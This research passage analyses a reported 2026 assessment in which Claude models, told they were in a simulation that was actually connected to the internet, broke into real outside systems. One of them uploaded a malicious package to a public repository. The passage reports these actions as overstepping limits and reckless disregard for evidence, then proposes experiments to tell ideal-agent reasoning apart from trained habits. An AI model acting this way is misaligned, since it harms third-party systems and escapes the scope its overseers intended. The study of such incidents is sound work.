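Incidents from 2026 give evidence about how trained systems act when their situation is not what they were told. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

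The incidents show that an interface can affect much more than its designers intend. A guarantee proved for the simulation would not have covered these actions, because the commands affected computers outside it. But the models still acted by sending commands and learned from the results. The error was about which environment the interface connected to, so these cases are not examples of something bypassing the agent's actions and percepts, as a magnet near its computer would.

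They also cannot show how the models reasoned. A Bayesian agent with a strong prior belief that it was in a simulation might have done the same. An agent that knew the systems were real but gave no weight to harming them might have too, as might a network that had learned to continue with cybersecurity exercises regardless of what it noticed. Anthropic's judgment that the models discounted the evidence describes what they did, and all three explanations are consistent with that.

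### Measurements that could separate the two views

For prediction, researchers could create families of sequences that look random but come from short, fast programs of equal length, and vary how often each family appears in training. If a network approximates Solomonoff induction well, it should learn the rare families from context nearly as quickly as the common ones. If its ability mainly reflects its training data, its errors should rise sharply as a family becomes rarer.

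Researchers could test an agent's choices by varying the evidence and the stakes separately in a securely isolated simulation. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and harming a real outsider at −10. It should continue only if it puts the probability that the outsider is real below 0.1. If it starts at 0.01 and then sees evidence that is twenty times as likely if the outsider is real than if the outsider is simulated, the probability rises to about 0.17, and it should stop. If the harm counted as only −5, the threshold would be 0.2 and it should continue.

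Researchers could estimate a model's beliefs and values from some of these choices and use them to predict its choices in quite different tasks. Accurate predictions would favor the view that the model acts like an ideal agent. If instead the point at which it stops depends on the wording of the task or its similarity to the training data, separate habits would explain the model's behavior better.

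A model that continues a task regardless of the evidence and the harm may have a fixed habit, or it may act only to maximize reward. To tell which, researchers could tell the model that finishing the task will now lower its reward. A model that maximizes reward should stop if it believes them, while one with a fixed habit should continue.
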